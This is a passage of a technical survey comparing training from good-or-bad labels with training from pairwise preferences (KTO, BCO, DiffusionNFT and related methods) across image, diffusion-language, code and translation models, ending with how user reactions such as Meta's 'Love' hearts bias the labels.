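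The correction could also help with ordinary feedback. Many users never press a thumbs-down button, and a chatbot message without a "Love" reaction is better described as unjudged than as bad. A developer could treat these messages as the mixture and those with a "Love" reaction as the good examples. The correction is valid only if the good outputs in the mixture resemble the labeled ones. If people press "Love" mainly during romantic roleplay, good answers about cooking won't meet that condition, and C-BPO would still make them less likely.

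## Using the labels on image generators and other diffusion models

KTO and policy-gradient methods need the probability of a finished output. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities, but it is harder to calculate for diffusion models, which many image generators use. During training, software mixes random noise into real images, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, often a few dozen. Many series of intermediate images can lead to the same final image, so its probability is a sum over all of them. Calculating this sum is slow, and faster methods give only an approximation or a bound.

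### Reweighting images by their labels

An early method, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023), avoids this probability. The researchers combined objects with counts, colors and backgrounds into about 2,700 prompts and generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Human labelers marked an image good if it matched its prompt and bad if it didn't, and could skip hard cases. They marked 46.5% good, but only 34.4% for prompts that specified just a count.

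The researchers then trained a small network to predict the labels, using a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. They also trained it to pick each good image's original prompt from altered versions, such as "green dog" in place of "red dog". A score based on the image alone or the prompt alone can't do this well, so the task discourages the network from judging the prompt instead of how well the image matches it. On new prompts, the network gave the higher score to the image people preferred about 80% of the time.

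Finally, they fine-tuned the generator on its own images, weighting each by its predicted reward r. For a diffusion model, this loss is

r · ‖ε − ε_θ‖²

where ε is the noise that the software added and ε_θ is the network's prediction of it. A bad image gets a weight near zero, so training ignores it instead of pushing the model away from it. If r equals P(good), the target is again the filtered model. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, add that reweighting struggles to discover outputs unlike those in the data.

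Nine people judged each comparison between the fine-tuned model and the original. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of them thought the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. But the original model did almost as well (46%) when the researchers generated 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards. Generating four times as many images therefore gave much of the benefit without fine-tuning.

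### KTO at each denoising step

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to images by applying its value function to single denoising steps. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, adds a random amount of noise to a labeled image and compares how well the policy and the reference model remove the last bit of it. The outcome of one step follows a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. If x_t is the noisier image and x_{t−1} the slightly cleaner one, the value of a good image at this step is

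σ(β · log[π(x_{t−1}|x_t)/π₀(x_{t−1}|x_t)] − reference point)

For a bad image, the expression inside σ changes sign. The log-ratio is proportional to the reference model's squared error minus the policy's. This difference is tiny, which is probably why the researchers set β to 5,000, compared with about 0.1 for text. If the policy lowers the error on a good image from 0.1200 to 0.1198, β times the difference is 1 (leaving aside constant factors and the reference point), and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

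The researchers derived the labels from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which users had chosen between two images for the same prompt. They labeled an image good if it had won at least once, even if it had lost every other comparison, and bad otherwise. This gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. To offset the imbalance, they drew good images 80% of the time during training.

The table shows how often Diffusion-KTO's images beat those of two other versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was trained on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO, the diffusion form of DPO, and the other was trained only to imitate the preferred images.

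| Judge | Against Diffusion-DPO (%) | Against imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 72 |
| ImageReward (predicts human preference) | 78.4 | 64.8 |
| LAION Aesthetics (predicts beauty ratings) | 74.2 | 56.4 |
| PickScore (predicts human preference) | 61.8 | 72.8 |
| CLIP (measures match with the prompt) | 53.2 | 64.8 |
| HPS v2 (predicts human preference) | 51.6 | 54.6 |

The human study collected only 300 responses across three comparisons. If they were split evenly, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the lead over Diffusion-DPO is probably real. However, Li and colleagues used the released Diffusion-DPO model instead of training one under the same conditions, so the lead could come from other differences in training rather than the loss.

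Another experiment compared three value functions on a toy problem with points in a plane. With log σ, the curve used in DPO, the model avoided the bad points so strongly that it also missed the good region. With a curve that bends the other way, it still produced some bad points, much like a model trained by imitation. KTO's σ gave the best balance between avoiding the bad points and reaching the good region.

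### Learning from better and worse samples

Both methods learned from fixed collections of labeled images. Flow-GRPO, the usual way to do reinforcement learning on newly generated images, applies GRPO to the individual denoising steps. It requires a sampler that adds noise at each step, and developers must store every intermediate image. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs only the finished images and their scores. NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning.

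The scores come from software. Some programs check objects or read text in the image, while others predict human preferences. Zheng and colleagues convert each score to a number r between 0 and 1 instead of applying a threshold. They subtract the average score for the prompt, divide by a constant, clip the result to between −1 and 1, and rescale it to between 0 and 1. If four images score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and the constant is 0.3, their values of r are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The method treats r as the probability that an image is good, where "good" is relative to other images for the same prompt.

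The network predicts a direction v, the added noise minus the clean image. Let v_θ be the policy's prediction and v_old that of a frozen earlier version, which generated the images. The loss is

r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

where

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_θ
v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_θ

Here β is a strength setting, not the weight of a KL penalty. With β = 1, v⁺ is the policy's prediction and v⁻ is that prediction reflected through v_old. Training on a bad image pulls v⁻ towards that image's v, which moves the policy's prediction the opposite way. A squared error has a minimum, so this push stops at a finite distance, unlike the push from a reversed fine-tuning loss.

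Suppose v is one-dimensional and, at some noisy image, averages 4 for good images, which have a quarter of the weight, and 0 for bad ones. The overall average is then 1. If v_old is also 1, the loss is lowest at v_θ = 2.5, a move of 1.5 towards the good images. The good and bad terms contribute equally to this move.

Because the loss is linear in r, it would also work with single human labels, but none of the paper's experiments used any.

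Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, counts and colors, rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. The starting score of 0.24 exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had switched off guidance, a standard technique for making images follow their prompts. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before this training.

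Without the loss term for bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once, whereas language models often learn well from good outputs alone. Training also became unstable when the researchers replaced v_old with the latest policy after every round, so they updated it gradually by averaging. According to *DiffusionART* (2026), developers must tune this averaging carefully. The paper's alternative combines all the rewards for a prompt into one direction of improvement. On a 13-billion-parameter video model, this method reached DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward with about a twelfth of the GPU time.

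### Training with guidance

Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionNFT and guidance interfere with each other. They trained a model to render text and measured its success with optical character recognition. Adding guidance with w = 4 after training cut the reward from 0.971 to 0.192. When they trained on guided images instead, the model collapsed.

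They trace the collapse to v_old. The good and bad terms balance only if v_old equals the average v of the re-noised generated images, and guided predictions generally don't meet this condition. In the one-dimensional example, the average is 1. If v_old were −3, an extreme case, the loss would be lowest at −3.5, so the policy would move by −0.5, away from the good images.

GuidanceNFT trains a second network on the guided images to estimate the correct average. It adds the difference between this estimate and v_old to both v⁺ and v⁻, and discards the extra network after training. Its rewards were slightly higher than those of DiffusionNFT without guidance, at 0.975 versus 0.971 for text and 0.914 versus 0.900 for GenEval. In the experiments, models with larger errors in the average also collapsed sooner, which supports the explanation.

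### Diffusion language models

Some language models also use diffusion. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps. The probability of its answer is as hard to compute as the probability of an image from a diffusion model.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to this model by replacing the log-probability with a lower bound, the ELBO. To estimate the ELBO, their software blanks out a random number of tokens, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives the missing tokens, and scales the sum to the full length. If 20 of 100 tokens are blank and their log-probabilities add up to −10, the estimate is −50. The software averages four or eight such estimates per answer. The implicit reward is the policy's average minus the reference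 model's.

The method, ELBO-KTO, also replaces KTO's reference point with the average implicit reward of the batch. This average equals the midpoint that BCO uses when the batch has equal numbers of good and bad answers. Computing the average requires no mismatched prompts and answers, and using it raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points compared with using no reference point.

The labels came from preference datasets in which each answer is labeled good or bad individually. The researchers split the UltraFeedback pairs into single answers themselves. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each set of answers to those of the original LLaDA, counting ties as half a win. LLaDA 1.5 is a version of LLaDA trained on about 350,000 pairs with a DPO-style loss.

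| Answers | kto-mix-14k (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Labeled good in the dataset | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Labeled bad in the dataset | 47.3 | 40.0 |

Jindal and colleagues caution that the results for ELBO-KTO and LLaDA 1.5 are not directly comparable. ELBO-KTO was trained on data from the same collections as the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5 was trained on a different mix. Training models with each loss on the same data would show whether the label format matters. The last row also shows that the labels are relative, since the "bad" answers in kto-mix-14k were nearly as good as LLaDA's own.

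In another test, the researchers removed some of the good or the bad answers and adjusted the weights to keep the two classes balanced. Removing good answers hurt results much more than removing bad ones.

### Errors in the estimated probabilities

Even if the estimated implicit reward is right on average, the loss can be wrong because σ is curved. Suppose an answer's true implicit reward is 10 above the reference point and β = 0.1, so its value should be σ(1), or 0.73. If the estimates are 0 and 20 equally often, the average value is only 0.69. Jindal and colleagues prove that, with both class weights at 1, the resulting error in the average loss is at most β/4 times the standard deviation of the estimates around the batch average. They use the same blanks for the policy and the reference model so that part of the noise cancels.

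More samples can't remove the gap between the lower bound and the true probability. This gap matters most for bad answers, because lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that a bad answer becomes less likely, whereas raising it for a good answer does guarantee a minimum probability. For this reason, Ma and colleagues describe a method, SPG, that uses an upper bound for incorrect answers.

### Beauty and fidelity in one label

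An image's quality is separate from how well it matches the prompt. Lee and colleagues asked their labelers mainly about the match with the prompt, and image quality fell. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, rose from 13.97 to 26.59 when they fine-tuned only on the labeled images. Adding unlabeled generated images and ordinary training pictures brought it down to 16.76. Some of the new model's images had oversaturated colors, probably because similar images had received high rewards.

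When people choose which image they prefer, their choice reflects both beauty and prompt match but doesn't separate them. Diffusion-KTO beat its starting model 86% of the time on predicted beauty and 62% of the time on CLIP's measure of prompt match. This suggests that training improved beauty more, although win rates from different scoring models aren't strictly comparable.

Narrow automatic rewards can do more damage. The next table shows how models that Liu and colleagues trained only to render text scored on qualities the reward did not measure.

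| Model | GenEval | Predicted beauty | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 0.283 | 4.99 | −0.59 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 0.636 | 5.25 | 0.82 |
| DiffusionNFT, no guidance | 0.035 | 4.21 | −1.68 |
| GuidanceNFT | 0.488 | 5.12 | 0.43 |

DiffusionNFT's images contained the requested words but had lost most of the scene around them. GuidanceNFT preserved much more of the scene, but on all three measures it still scored below the untrained model with guidance.

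Rewarding several qualities together helps. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on five scores, and it reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text. Its predicted beauty, which was not among the five, rose from 5.13 to 6.01. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that training on GenEval alone often produced the right objects with missing or simplified backgrounds. A KL penalty only delayed this, since models trained with and without it produced similar-looking images at the same reward. Adding a score for human preference gave richer scenes, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts in long runs, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

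## What experiments show against pairwise preferences

To find out whether good-or-bad labels or pairwise preferences produce the better model for the same effort, a fair experiment would spend the same rating budget on each format, use the same prompts and tune both training methods equally carefully. It would also let both methods sample new outputs during training, or neither. Hardly any experiment does all of this. Most researchers take an existing dataset of pairwise comparisons and train one model on the pairs with DPO. They then split each pair into a good and a bad output and train a second model on those with KTO or BCO.

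Splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad output keeps the prompts and outputs the same for both models, but it doesn't measure differences in cost, because both models depend on comparisons that someone has already paid for. The split also gives KTO unusually convenient data, since the classes are balanced and the prompt alone doesn't predict the label. Clicks from real users have neither property. However, the split also puts KTO at a disadvantage, because it labels an acceptable output bad whenever the other output was better.

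Tuning can also determine which method wins. KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so using the same rate for both puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. When DPO on a fixed dataset loses to reinforcement learning on new outputs, the gap may be due more to the new outputs than to the labels.

### KTO and DPO in 2024

In their main experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama models (7 to 30 billion). GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against the target answers for supervised fine-tuning. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. When both started from the raw pretrained model, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Without supervised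 fine-tuning first, models trained with DPO rambled and invented whole conversations, while those trained with KTO kept their answers at about the usual length.

The ties among small models are weak evidence, because methods that barely improve a model will perform about the same. In a related experiment, none of the methods tested improved much on supervised fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters or below.

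In the same experiment, PPO trained on a fixed dataset with rewards of +1 and −1 matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse. Since the methods differed significantly only from 13 billion parameters up, the informative results are the loss on Llama-30B and the match on Llama-13B, where the two constant rewards were as useful as the intact pairs.

KTO had its largest lead with a fine-tuned Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

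| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both outputs of each pair | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one output of each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 11.6 |

KTO had an advantage over DPO because it took about twice as many update steps. All methods used batches of 32 examples, and splitting each pair into two examples doubled the number of examples for KTO. Training KTO on only one output from each pair removes this advantage and halves the amount of text. KTO then still led DPO by 10.0 points on GSM8K, down from 13.5, and by 5.8 points on BBH, down from 8.5.

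The learning rate can't explain the lead over DPO, because the researchers used DPO's default rate for every method. But DPO hardly changed the starting model's score on GSM8K and lowered its score on BBH, so DPO's default settings may have been a poor fit for this model.

Human judges also favored KTO over DPO. Paid workers compared answers from Mistral-7B models, trained with each method on OpenAssistant, with the answers in that dataset, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. In 214 comparisons for each method, the workers preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a significant difference. When GPT-4 judged a similar test, the rates were closer, at 65.2% and 60.0%. The workers skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, so this result applies to general conversation.

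### BCO and a different result for KTO

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but usually did worse than DPO. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, a smaller collection of conversations, and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. BCO performed about as well as DPO, and its leads on the two larger models with UltraFeedback were not significant.

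The two studies therefore disagree about KTO on the same dataset. Both used DPO's default learning rate for every method, so a low rate for KTO can't fully explain the disagreement. They used different starting models and tests, and answer length may also have contributed, since automated judges often favor longer answers. On Capybara, the smallest Llama model's answers averaged 323 tokens after KTO, 387 after DPO and 417 after BCO, and Jung and colleagues note that win rates rose roughly in proportion to length.

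Their other experiment comes closer to real good-or-bad labels. In HelpSteer2, annotators gave each answer its own helpfulness score, and most of the prompts came from real users. Jung and colleagues labeled an answer good if it had the top score of 4 and bad otherwise. For DPO, they paired the two answers to each prompt and dropped the ties. They trained KTO and BCO on the same 7,221 prompts to keep the comparison fair.

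About 39% of the 14,442 answers were good. Because ties had been removed, no prompt had two good answers, so about 77% of the prompts had one good and one bad answer. For these prompts, the labels contain the same information as the pairs. For the other 23%, both answers were bad, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less bad one, while BCO trained it to avoid both.

BCO beat DPO on all four models in this experiment, but KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. Two models that had already been through post-training were also trained and then tested on standard benchmarks of difficult requests. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

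| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The confidence intervals for Arena-Hard extend about two points either way, so those of BCO and DPO overlap for both models. BCO may gain from treating two poor answers as poor instead of ranking them, but it also trained on the good answers more often, because the researchers oversampled them. The labels came from trained annotators who scored two answers per prompt, not from natural feedback. Jung and colleagues name the lack of a real benchmark with good-or-bad annotations as their main limitation.

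### Code, tool calls and translation

Automatic tests can label a program without comparing it to another program. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three models, with 1.5, 3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each write eight programs per problem. For each model and problem, they kept at most one program that passed the tests and at most one that failed. They set the learning rate twice as high for KTO as for DPO, which is closer to the usual advice than using the same rate for both.

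Across seven benchmarks and three models, KTO scored higher in 7 of 21 comparisons, DPO scored higher in 6, and they tied in 8. The largest difference was 2.4 percentage points on HumanEval, or four of its 164 problems. So with reliable labels on the models' own outputs, the two losses performed almost equally well.

Labeling each function in a program helped more than labeling only the whole program. Nechnech and colleagues divided each program into functions, tested each function separately and added a KTO loss for each one. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.8% with this method, compared with 11.5% with either ordinary KTO or DPO. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 12.7%, compared with 11.6% with KTO. To check the labels, they replaced the functions labeled bad in failing programs with correct ones. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9%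 when they replaced functions at random.

In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied nearly identical outputs. Their models had to call software tools with the right arguments. For each correct call, another language model produced a faulty version, often by changing only a few tokens. One faulty call passes a polygon-area function an extra argument, "n": 4, which belongs to a different function.

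DPO's gradient is proportional to the difference between the log-probability gradients of the good and bad calls. The tokens before the error are the same in both calls, so their contributions cancel, and only the changed token and those after it affect the gradient. Cui and colleagues saw DPO's gradient become very small and the probabilities of both calls fall. They argue that KTO avoids this because it weights the two calls separately. If the good call has the larger weight, the shared tokens get a net push upward.

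That condition often fails with the default settings. Nearly identical outputs have nearly identical implicit rewards, so KTO pushes the good one up about as hard as it pushes the bad one down, and on the tokens they share the two pushes cancel almost as fully as in DPO. Raising λ_D to 1.33 while keeping λ_U at 1 would leave those tokens with a net upward push a quarter as strong as the push from a good output alone.

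The experiment also doesn't show whether good-or-bad labels work better than pairwise preferences. KTO raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for correct tools and arguments from 64.7 to 73.4, but Cui and colleagues report only training curves for DPO, not its accuracy. On the Tool-Alpaca benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.4 with PPO using a learned reward model and 59.2 with KTO. But the PPO run had collapsed because the reward model gave a high score to an answer full of irrelevant code, so its result doesn't show what pairwise preferences can achieve.

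*Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts* (Vo, Nguyen and Ha, 2026) reports that DPO performed better in training a model of about 60 million parameters to translate manuscripts in a historical Vietnamese script. People had verified the preferred translations, and the researchers had deliberately made the rejected ones worse.

| Training | BLEU-4 | Semantic similarity | F1 |
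|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.509 | 0.819 | not reported |
| PPO, pairwise reward model | 0.649 | 0.889 | 0.773 |
| DPO | 0.654 | 0.899 | 0.770 |
| KTO | 0.646 | 0.875 | 0.765 |

DPO beat KTO on every measure of translation quality, though by small margins that Vo and colleagues describe as trends. PPO had the best F1, which measures word overlap with the verified translation. All three runs made only one pass through 2,362 training pages. They also used the same learning rate, so KTO may again have learned too slowly.

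### When comparing beats scoring

None of these experiments gave the two formats equal labeling budgets. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) studied the labeling itself in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker either estimated a number for every item, such as a person's age in a photograph, or picked the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

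Workers finished the comparison version sooner in every task, but it grouped the items into pairs and so needed half as many judgments. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyzes data from six such experiments, fit this reading. The last two columns below show the median time divided by the number of judgments.

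| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Guessing ages | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 11 | 9 |

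For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "errors" are disagreements between workers. Comparing was more accurate than scoring on every task, but a single comparison was clearly faster than a single score only for spelling and distances. Workers also had to give scores as numbers on long scales, such as miles. They wouldn't need to choose a number when giving good-or-bad labels, so the accuracy gap could be smaller.

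Shah and colleagues then asked how many judgments each format needs. In their model, item i has a quality wᵢ. A score is wᵢ plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c, and item i beats item j when wᵢ − wⱼ plus noise with standard deviation σ_o is positive. The noise is normal and independent, and it doesn't vary between workers. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, or over all pairs of them, the average squared error per item is

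scoring: d·σ_c²/n
comparing: between 0.0008κ · d·σ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · d·σ_o²/n

These are worst-case errors for the best possible estimator when n is large. The constant κ equals Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and all qualities lie between −B and B. The theorem also assumes that B and σ_o are known.

Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so the choice depends on the noise, not on the number of answers or judgments. The bounds on the error from comparing are too wide to give the exact break-even point. With 100 answers, 10,000 judgments and B = σ_o = 1, they run from about 0.0000002 to 101, although guessing zero for every answer would never give an error above 1.

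If the answers are close in quality, the usual large-sample approximation gives a more useful result. The next table shows this approximation for 100 answers to one prompt and 10,000 judgments, with σ_c = 1. The table also includes good-or-bad labels, which Shah and colleagues did not study. For these labels, a rater is assumed to say "good" when the noisy score passes a known threshold.

| Judgment | Squared error per answer |
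|---|---|
| Numerical score | 0.010 |
| Good-or-bad label, answers at the threshold | 0.016 |
| Good-or-bad label, answers two units from the threshold | 0.076 |
| Comparison, σ_o = 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Comparison, σ_o = 1 | 0.008 |

σ_o would be 1.41 if people silently scored both answers and subtracted one score from the other. A comparison would then be about as informative as a good-or-bad label on an answer near the threshold. Comparisons are more informative if people judge a difference more precisely than that, or if most answers are far from the threshold. Differences between raters' thresholds would also add noise to the labels but not to the comparisons. But a rater has to read two answers to make one comparison, so for long texts the same budget might yield nearly twice as many labels as comparisons.

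The error also depends on which pairs raters compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2015 extension of this work, shows that the total error grows as d²/n when raters compare every pair, or compare every item with one common reference. It grows at least as fast as d³/n when they compare each item only with the next in a chain. Good-or-bad labels resemble the design with a common reference, because raters judge every answer against the same threshold.

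Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few comparisons and a few scores on items with known answers and measuring the noise. In their test with five workers per format, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), while scores had slightly less error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons produced a better ordering of the items in all three tasks.

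### Paired, unpaired, scarce and noisy data

Neither format is reliably better for data that already come in pairs. Reported results for KTO on UltraFeedback differ from each other by more than most of the differences in the code and translation studies, so a developer learns more from running both losses, each with its own learning rate, than from the published rankings.

DPO can use naturally unpaired data only when some prompts have both a good and a bad output, which is rare when nearly all outputs get the same label. KTO and BCO can use every label. These experiments don't show whether a company should train on its users' clicks or pay for comparisons. That would require a trial in which both methods get data of equal cost. The HelpSteer2 experiment comes closest, but it used the same annotators' scores for both methods.

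Some experiments support using KTO when good outputs are scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the good outputs before training Llama-7B and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. But they kept all the bad outputs, so 55% of the labels remained even after the largest cut. Jindal and colleagues found that, with a diffusion language model, losing good answers hurt performance much more than losing bad ones. In a second test, Ethayarajh and colleagues used only one output per prompt from OpenAssistant, which left KTO with 72% less data. KTO won 63.1% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

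Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO to do better when they contain many. The translation study, which used verified pairs, is consistent with the prediction about DPO. The closest evidence for the prediction about KTO comes from reward models, where Sun and colleagues found that classifiers had the clearest advantage when many preferences were wrong.

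KTO's tolerance for label errors has limits, however. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced their test results with a language model's judgments, training produced worse models. The language model recognized 94.1% of the faulty functions but wrongly rejected nearly half of the correct ones. The researchers didn't train DPO on equally noisy pairs, so its results might have worsened just as much.

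## When users' approval is a poor measure of quality

In the experiments above, annotators, automatic tests and language models labeled every output they received, whereas a product's users rate answers only when they choose to. Users are also rating answers to their own questions, so a thumbs-up can reflect how an answer made them feel as much as how good it was.

### Who reacts

Users know what they wanted from an answer, while paid raters have to guess, but few users react. At Meta, about one chatbot message in a thousand received a "Love" reaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, estimated satisfaction from the wording of users' prompts, partly because the thumbs buttons produced far less data. About 0.2% of the 36,000 turns were extremely negative and 0.03% were extremely positive. Users may have been angry more often than delighted,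 or they may have been more likely to express anger than delight.

Users who rate answers can also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot has two answers to the egg question, one chatty and encouraging, the other brief. Each satisfies 80% of users, but not the same 80%. The chatbot shows each answer to 20,000 people. Half are talkative and press a thumbs button 10% of the time, and the other half are busy and do so 1% of the time.

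| | Chatty answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Talkative users satisfied | 95% | 65% |
| Busy users satisfied | 65% | 95% |
| All users satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Thumbs-up | 1,015 | 745 |
| Thumbs-down | 85 | 355 |
| Good rate among reactions | 92% | 68% |

Training on these labels would favor the chatty answer, and collecting more labels wouldn't help. A developer who knows how often each group reacts can give each busy user's label ten times the weight of a talkative user's, which brings both answers back to 80%. This correction doesn't work if satisfied and dissatisfied people in the same group react at different rates, because the developer can't see who was satisfied.

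### What silence means

Many products record only positive reactions, such as hearts or copied text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe such a reaction as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables: whether the user was satisfied, and whether the user is someone who would react to a satisfying answer of this kind. If the probabilities are p and t, the answer gets a reaction with probability p · t, and the chance that a silent user was satisfied is

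p(1 − t)/(1 − pt)

Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users signal approval of 5% of the good answers and none of the bad ones. Then 79% of the answers without a signal are good, so a missing signal is almost no evidence that an answer is bad. The kind of answer also affects the signal. People often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they like it. If developers label every uncopied message bad, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people copy.

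Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate p and another to estimate t. In the case above, a silent example then counts as 79% good and 21% bad, and training updates these shares as the estimates change. They tested the method on annotated datasets by hiding all the bad labels and some of the good ones. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained 52% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 15% for a model trained with silence counted as bad. The gap narrowed to about 10 percentage points when 90% of satisfied users reacted.

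The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated shares are already correct, which the data can't guarantee. A 4% reaction rate could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 5% of those react, or that 40% are satisfied and 10% of those react. Swapping the two networks' outputs would also leave every predicted reaction rate unchanged. Simulated users' tendency to react depended on whether they were satisfied, not on the topic or their personality, so the method still needs a test on real clicks with a separate measure of satisfaction.

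### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Han and colleagues tested this kind of training on live users. They chose the "Love" (heart) reaction partly because it correlated with users staying. New users who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages with a heart had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that better answers kept people, since those who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

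The researchers first checked whether their classifier could predict users' reactions to a new model. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the classifier's average score for each version with the change in Love reactions measured in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the classifier's scores, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay reliable for a model that has been.

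Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both from reward models trained on annotators' pairwise preferences. The versions differed in the weight given to the Love classifier, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. At each step, the model produced four answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest reward. Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

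| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 1,280 reactions per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this rise and 1% to 19% for the smaller gain. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same users.

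Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 between the first and last versions is easier to interpret, since annotators should prefer the better of two answers that far apart about 56% of the time. That loss is noticeable but not severe. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

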